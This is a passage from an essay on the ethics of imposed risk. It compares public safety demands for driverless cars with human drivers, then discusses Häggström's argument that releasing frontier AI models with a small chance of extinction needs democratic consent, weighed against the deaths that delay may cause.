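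This argument works against someone who claims that driverless cars would make things worse overall. It does not refute the view that causing deaths is worse than allowing them, which Bostrom and Ord leave open. Someone who holds that view could consistently refuse to introduce the first fleet, because it would kill five more pedestrians a year, and also refuse to remove it once people relied on it, because 55 more passengers would die. This looks exactly like status quo bias, but anyone who holds the view should still be able to explain why not causing five deaths matters more than preventing 55.

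### How safe do people want machines to be?

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, analysed answers from 4,566 people across three studies to measure how safe a driverless car must be before people will ride in it. In the first study, only 11% of Americans would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, people on average wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%.

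People's high opinion of their own driving explains some of this. The typical participant in the first study thought that about two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the third study, the researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then rated themselves lower and expected less of human drivers, but they demanded almost as much of driverless cars as before.

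In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in China and South Korea to rate how acceptable various rates of road death would be, with some participants rating human driving and others rating driverless cars. To be equally acceptable, driverless cars had to be about four to five times as safe. The ratio was lower for injuries, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, so they would already meet this requirement.

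Part of the demand is clearly a mistake. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If the two kinds of failure are equally severe, this preference makes sense only for someone who thinks harm caused by a vaccine is at least 100 times worse than the same harm from a lack of protection. Someone who keeps driving because a self-driving car might fail can make the same error.

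But wanting a large margin of safety can be reasonable. Most drivers can be safer than average if a few are very dangerous. If a tenth of drivers have half of all crashes, the other drivers crash 44% less often than average. A self-driving car 10% safer than average would crash 62% more often than those drivers.

People may also doubt that a car is as safe as its maker claims. Liu, Wang and Vincent told Chinese students that a driverless car was as safe as an average driver. The students found its risk less acceptable than a taxi driver's, and lower trust explained the difference, while fear did not. Participants in the British workshops distrusted information from manufacturers and preferred independent certification. Confirming a small improvement in the death rate could take billions of miles of driving, so asking for a large one protects people against exaggerated claims.

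However, these answers are a poor guide to what people will do. Half of the South Korean participants would accept human driving only if its death rate were about an eighth of the actual rate, yet people there still drive. Britons' answers also vary with the question. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 37% would use a car as safe as a careful and competent driver, and 57% would use one that was slightly safer.

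Most of these questions are about what people would accept for themselves. People can refuse to ride in a driverless car without justifying it, because they are withholding their own consent. But they need a justification to stop others from riding in one, and "I would not feel safe in it" is not enough. A pedestrian can give the better reason that the car puts them at greater risk than the traffic it replaces.

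### Risking everyone's life

Nobody can opt out of the risk from an AI system that might kill everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares releasing such a system to a reckless taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

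Häggström was writing about OpenAI's GPT-5 shortly before its release in August 2025. He concedes that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he argues that OpenAI's obligation to hold back was even greater than the driver's, because far more lives were at stake, nobody could reliably estimate the risk, and OpenAI, unlike the driver, had not asked.

He also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If companies took a 2% chance with each new model instead, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

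Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not think every person should have a veto. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that individual vetoes would block any project that affects many people, while anything weaker is not really informed consent.

Defenders of a faster launch can reply that delay also kills people who have not consented to it. The taxi example makes waiting seem almost harmless, but it would not be if one passenger were having a heart attack and five minutes' delay raised their chance of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping the gap would then cause 0.04 deaths on average and prevent about 0.1, so a relative who insisted on waiting would be imposing a risk too. Bostrom develops this reply furthest in his timing models, which count the people who die of age and disease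 before superintelligence arrives.

The reply shows that lack of consent cannot settle the matter by itself, because waiting lacks universal consent too. But the reply justifies a launch only if the launch would save enough people. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 16 months. No single chatbot release comes close to preventing that many deaths. A superintelligence that cured ageing might, so the reply is much stronger for Bostrom's question than for the release of GPT-5.

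The reply also doesn't give a company the right to decide alone. One patient can accept a drug's risk while another waits, but everyone shares a risk of extinction, so those who want to hurry and those who want to wait need a fair way to settle the choice. An American election would be fairer than a decision by a company's managers, but it would give a vote to only about 4% of the people at risk. Häggström therefore wants regulation in the United States first, then binding international agreements. Negotiating them would take time, and some people whom an earlier launch might have saved would die in the meantime.
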